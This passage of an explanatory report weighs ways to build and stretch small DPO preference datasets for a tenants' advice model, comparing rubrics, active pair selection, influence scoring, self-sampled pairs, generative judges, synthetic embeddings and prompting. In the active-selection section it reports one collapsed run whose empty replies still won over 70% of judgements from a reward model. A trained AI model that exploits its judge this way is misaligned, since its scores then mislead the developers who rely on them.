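| 330 pairs, one verdict each | 5 hours | 119 | 267 |
| 300 pairs, two verdicts each, disputed pairs removed | 5 hours | 159 | 269 |
| 600 pairs, one verdict each | 50 hours | 216 | 486 |

Second verdicts are clearly the better use of five hours if 20% of the labels are wrong, but the two options are about equal if only 5% are. The calculation assumes that the two people make independent mistakes, and no experiment here confirms the figures. It also leaves out the main benefit of a second housing adviser, which is that they can show the developer which verdicts reflect personal taste.

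A rubric takes perhaps two hours to write, and the developer can use it in every later step. It should be specific enough for another person to apply. For example, "asks for the tenant's location if the question doesn't give it" is a usable criterion, but "is suitably careful" is too vague because each labeller still has to decide what counts as careful.

Most of the evidence on rubrics concerns models as judges. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), one model learns from chosen and rejected answers to write a rubric for each prompt, and a second model uses that rubric to decide which of two new answers is better. *C2* (2026) shows that a poor rubric can be worse than none, because a judge model became less accurate when it used rubrics it had written itself. The paper proposes training the judge on both helpful and misleading rubrics, using about 5,000 examples. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this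 way averaged 78.5%, as good as an ordinary judge with rubrics from a model four times its size.

These results don't show how much a human-written rubric improves hand-made pairs. The developer can test their own rubric quickly by asking the second adviser to judge 30 pairs without it and another 30 with it. If the two advisers don't agree more often with the rubric, it needs rewriting before anyone uses it on the remaining pairs.

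### Choosing pairs by algorithm

In active selection, a team tries to get verdicts on the answer pairs from which the model can learn most. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Random Is Hard to Beat* using online DPO, where the model writes new answers throughout training. At each step, the model wrote several answers to each prompt in a batch. The researchers chose some pairs of these answers, asked an automatic judge for verdicts, and ran a DPO update.

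Their active method kept the prompts where the model was least certain of its answers, then the answer pairs with the widest gap in implicit reward. They compared this with choosing pairs at random. Each setting used LoRA, 10,000 examples, 625 updates and three random seeds. The table shows some of the average win rates against the model before DPO. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini are language models, while Skywork and Beaver are reward models.

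| Task | Judge | Trained model | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma, 2 billion | 54.9% | 75.9% |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 92.5% | 72.0% |
| General instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 54.7% | 49.0% |
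| General instructions | Skywork | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 42.6% | 61.5% |

Random choice had a higher average than active selection in 17 of the 27 comparisons. A cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 9 seconds with random choice and 181 seconds with active selection. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection offers little or no benefit, probably because a capable model's own answers are already varied and informative.

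The exceptions mostly come from unstable runs. With Gemma and the Beaver judge, random selection lowered the average score on general ability tests by 9.6 points, while active selection left it unchanged. The random runs varied widely between seeds, which suggests that only some collapsed. In one Gemma run, the model eventually gave an empty reply to all 16 sampled prompts, yet its win rate under the Beaver judge was above 70%.

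The study covers one active method and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so another method might do better. It also compares ways of choosing from a large pool, and the tenants' developer doesn't have one. If the developer obtains 1,000 real questions from a tenants' organisation, picking 300 at random is a sound default. If they picked at random from questions they invented themselves, the dataset would still leave out the lodgers.

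### A pair's value depends on the model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that no pair is good or bad in itself, because a pair that helps one model may harm another. They estimated each pair's influence by comparing two gradients:

$$I(d) = \nabla L_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell_d$$

Here $\nabla \ell_d$ is the gradient of the loss on training pair $d$, and $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ is the average gradient over a separate validation set. If the product is positive, an update on the pair should also lower the validation loss.

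Pairs with moderate influence worked better than those with the highest influence, which ought to have been the best. Zhang and colleagues divided 5,000 pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third. Only the middle third steadily reduced the loss on new pairs. The lowest third increased it, and the highest third reduced it at first and then increased it. The researchers' explanation is that the validation pairs also contain people's imperfect verdicts, so a pair can fit them too well.

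Computing the influence of 5,000 pairs took about ten hours for a one-billion-parameter model. A faster approximation, which needs no gradients, took five minutes. This approximation was then used to select 64% of a large dataset for each of two 8-billion-parameter models. The table shows win rates against the SFT model on new prompts from the same source.

| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
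| All | 77.6% | 61.4% |
| The selected pairs | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| The pairs left out | 64.3% | 54.8% |

Training Llama on a random 64% of the pairs gave only 74.8%, so the improvement came from the choice of pairs. The selected sets also differed between models and overlapped more within a model family, which supports the claim that a pair's value depends on the model. The evidence that some pairs do harm is weaker, since training on the excluded pairs still usually beat SFT alone.

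The tenants' developer can't copy the method, because it needs a model trained on the validation set, and Zhang and colleagues set aside a fifth of a very large dataset for that. But the developer can still apply the idea before anyone writes a pair, by putting the 300 questions to the untrained model and reading its answers. If the model already asks for the tenant's location in 90% of its answers, a hundred pairs teaching that habit would be mostly wasted. The developer should repeat this check after changing the base model.

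### Letting the model write both answers

The simplest way to get more preference pairs from a small set of questions is to have the model write the answers. The developer runs SFT if needed, samples four answers to each question from the resulting model at a temperature above zero, and ranks them. Each question then gives up to six pairs, so a hundred questions give up to 600.

Zhang and colleagues tested a method of this kind, RS-DPO, which builds pairs from the SFT model's own answers. It beat DPO trained on the full original dataset in seven of eight tests. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, its win rate was 84.8% for Llama, compared with 78.4% for DPO, and 74.1% for Qwen, compared with 63.9%. Those runs drew on a dataset with tens of thousands of prompts, so they don't show what 100 questions would achieve.

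Sampling answers instead of writing them removes some errors, because the developer's own prose no longer distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones. But the rankings still reflect the developer's taste, and a single misjudgement now affects several pairs. If the developer ranks the best of four answers last, three of the six pairs are wrong. The answers may also be too similar, which increases the risk of likelihood displacement. If all four state the same wrong notice period, the developer can fix this by correcting the best answer by hand.

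### Training a judge on a few thousand pairs

Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GFRIEND*, expand a dataset by generating new judgements of the same answers. The product is a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before picking the better of two answers. Training has four steps:

1. SFT teaches a language model to reason in writing about questions.
2. For every labelled pair, the model writes several judgements without knowing which answer the person preferred.
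3. The label sorts these judgements into right and wrong, and the model's confidence in its own wording sorts them further into strong and weak.
4. Every right judgement forms a pair with every wrong one, and a weighted version of DPO trains on these new pairs.

Five judgements, of which two are right and three wrong, therefore produce six training pairs from one human verdict. The weight of each pair is

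$$w = \log\left(1 + e^{\alpha|g^+ - g^-|}\right)$$

where $g^+$ is 2 for a strong right judgement and 1 for a weak one, $g^-$ is −2 or −1 for the wrong ones, and α sets how much the difference matters. With α = 1, a pair of strong judgements has a weight of 4.02 and a pair of weak ones 2.13.

The method started from 3,000 pairs, which is "few-shot" only by the standards of reward models. On a medical test set, the trained 8-billion-parameter model agreed with the label 83% of the time, compared with 68% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same number of pairs. In a separate test of the components, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 66.2% without the weighted loss and to 67.9% without the sampled judgements.

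This process can multiply wrong labels. Suppose the developer marks the worse answer as chosen, and four of the model's five judgements correctly favour the other one. Those four now count as "wrong", and all four new pairs teach the model to prefer the mistaken reasoning. The pairs also get more weight if the model was confident. Obvious slips do less damage, because when all five judgements contradict the label, there is no "right" judgement to pair them with. Errors multiply on questions the model finds hard, where the developer is also most likely to be mistaken.

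### Synthetic pairs inside the model

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, create extra preference data as embeddings instead of text. They pass each answer through a language model and keep its embedding, the list of numbers that the last layer produces. A small network, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress these embeddings and restore them. They then add a little random noise to a compressed embedding and restore it, which gives the embedding of an imaginary answer close to the original. Finally, they combine real and imaginary chosen answers with real and imaginary rejected ones and train a small reward model on the result.

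The experiment started with 1,000 pairs and tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 16 answers to new prompts. A stronger reward model then scored the picks.

| Training data | General conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real pairs | 1.43 | 0.78 |
| Expanded to twice the size | 1.86 | 1.25 |
| Expanded to four times | 1.94 | 1.44 |
| Expanded to eight times | 2.20 | 1.48 |

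Generating and labelling extra text instead, then retraining a whole language model on it, reached 1.93 and 1.23 at eight times the size. Generating the data took 3.6 hours, compared with 0.2 hours for the embeddings.

Tao and colleagues also tried starting with only 100 real pairs, fewer than the tenants' developer has. Expanding them fourfold raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93. That gain is worthwhile, but 0.93 is still well below the 1.43 reached with 1,000 real pairs in the main conversation experiment.

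They prove that, under certain conditions, the synthetic pairs nearly preserve the original preference. If $r$ is the best possible reward function of this kind, $e_w$ and $e_l$ the original embeddings and $\hat e_w$ and $\hat e_l$ the synthetic ones, then with high probability

$$r(\hat e_w) - r(\hat e_l) \;\ge\; r(e_w) - r(e_l) - A\,\sigma\sqrt{d} - B\,\varepsilon$$

The last two terms are the possible losses from adding noise of size σ in $d$ dimensions and from imperfect restoration with error ε. $A$ and $B$ are constants. The guarantee is reassuring for a correctly labelled pair, but for a mislabelled pair the gap on the right is already negative, so the guarantee doesn't prevent the copies from inheriting the error. The imaginary answers also stay near the real ones, so they add no new topics and keep patterns such as long chosen answers.

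The method also can't directly enlarge a DPO dataset, because DPO needs the probabilities of actual words, which these synthetic answers don't have. It can still give the developer a better judge for choosing between drafts.

### What training services advise

Companies that sell or support DPO training give very different advice on dataset size. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) recommends thousands to tens of thousands of pairs, although its demonstration uses 500. Hugging Face's course page *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* suggests at least about 1,000 good pairs for a single domain. Together AI gives no number, and OpenPipe says DPO can work with "just a few preference pairs" but warns that it is much harder to get right than SFT.

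| Service | Suggested number of pairs | Advice on SFT |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands to tens of thousands | Run it first, on some of the chosen answers |
| Hugging Face | At least about 1,000; 10,000 or more for robust results | Run it first |
| OpenPipe | A few can be enough | Easier to get right than DPO |
| Together AI | None | Run it first if the data is unlike the model's pretraining text |

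None of the four cites an experiment to support its advice on size. OpenPipe reports customer results, such as a drop from 12.7% to 3.0% in the share of answers with invented information, but not how many pairs produced them. Hugging Face's figure of 1,000 happens to match the dataset size below which SFT alone did best in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments. That could justify doing SFT with a smaller dataset, but it isn't evidence that DPO starts working at 1,000 pairs.

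The advice to run SFT first has better support, though the services don't cite that evidence. When Raghavendra and colleagues gave less than 10% of the budget to SFT before preference training, results on analytical tests such as school mathematics improved by 15% to 20%. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* gives a reason similar to Together AI's, that the starting model must already have been trained on text like that in the pairs. AWS's *DPO* likewise presents the method as a way to improve on the results of SFT.

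A lower β lets the model move farther from the reference model. This follows from the DPO loss, and OpenAI and Thinking Machines describe the same effect. Hugging Face wrongly describes a lower β as more conservative and recommends lowering it when the model overfits, which would loosen the constraint instead of tightening it.

### Leaving the weights alone

The developer could also put the rubric and a few of the best pairs in the prompt instead of training the model. If a criterion turns out to be wrong, they can correct it in a minute. The model's weights don't change, so training can't erode its refusals.

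OpenAI's demonstration unintentionally shows why a team might test a prompt before building a preference dataset. To give a shop's assistant an enthusiastic tone, OpenAI had GPT-4.1 mini write friendly answers under one instruction and blunt answers under another, then trained the same model on 400 pairs to prefer the friendly ones. On 50 test questions, its average friendliness rose by 0.45 from 2.525, on a scale from 0 to 4. OpenAI didn't report testing the untrained model with the friendly instruction, although that instruction had produced every preferred answer. In the one example shown, the trained model is polite but much less exuberant than the answers it learned from.

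Direct comparisons between a few hundred preference pairs and a well-written prompt are hard to find. The closest figures come from Zhao and colleagues' medical test, which measured models' ability to judge rather than give advice.

| Judge | Training on the medical pairs | Agreement with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | None | 51% |
| Llama 3 as an ordinary reward model | 3,000 pairs | 68% |
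| Llama 3 with *GFRIEND* | 3,000 pairs | 83% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | None | 80% |
| GPT-4o | None | 81% |

Training greatly improved the small model, but it finished only two points ahead of a general model that had not been trained on any of the pairs. On a test of 500 questions, that is a difference of about ten answers, which could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet both date from 2024, and developers can now prompt much stronger models.

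Hosted training is also short-lived. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, according to its reference page on DPO. New users can't join, and eligible existing customers can start jobs only until January 6, 2027. GPT-4.1 mini and every model trained from it shut down eight days later. The guide's evaluation steps use a service that OpenAI's *Deprecations* says will close on November 30, 2026. A team can reuse its rubric and set of real questions with the next model, but not its trained weights.

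Training is still worth trying when the prompt contains the right instruction but the model often fails to follow it. One of OpenPipe's customers stated a word limit in the prompt, but 31% of the summaries exceeded it. DPO cut this to 7%. Training also makes sense when tenants' messages must stay on the charity's own computer and only a small model will run there, or when the adviser answers so many questions that a long prompt becomes expensive.

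The tenants' developer can find out which case applies by running the prompted model on 100 real questions and marking the answers against the rubric. If 20 answers fail in the same way, those answers, each paired with a corrected version, are the first pairs worth training on.
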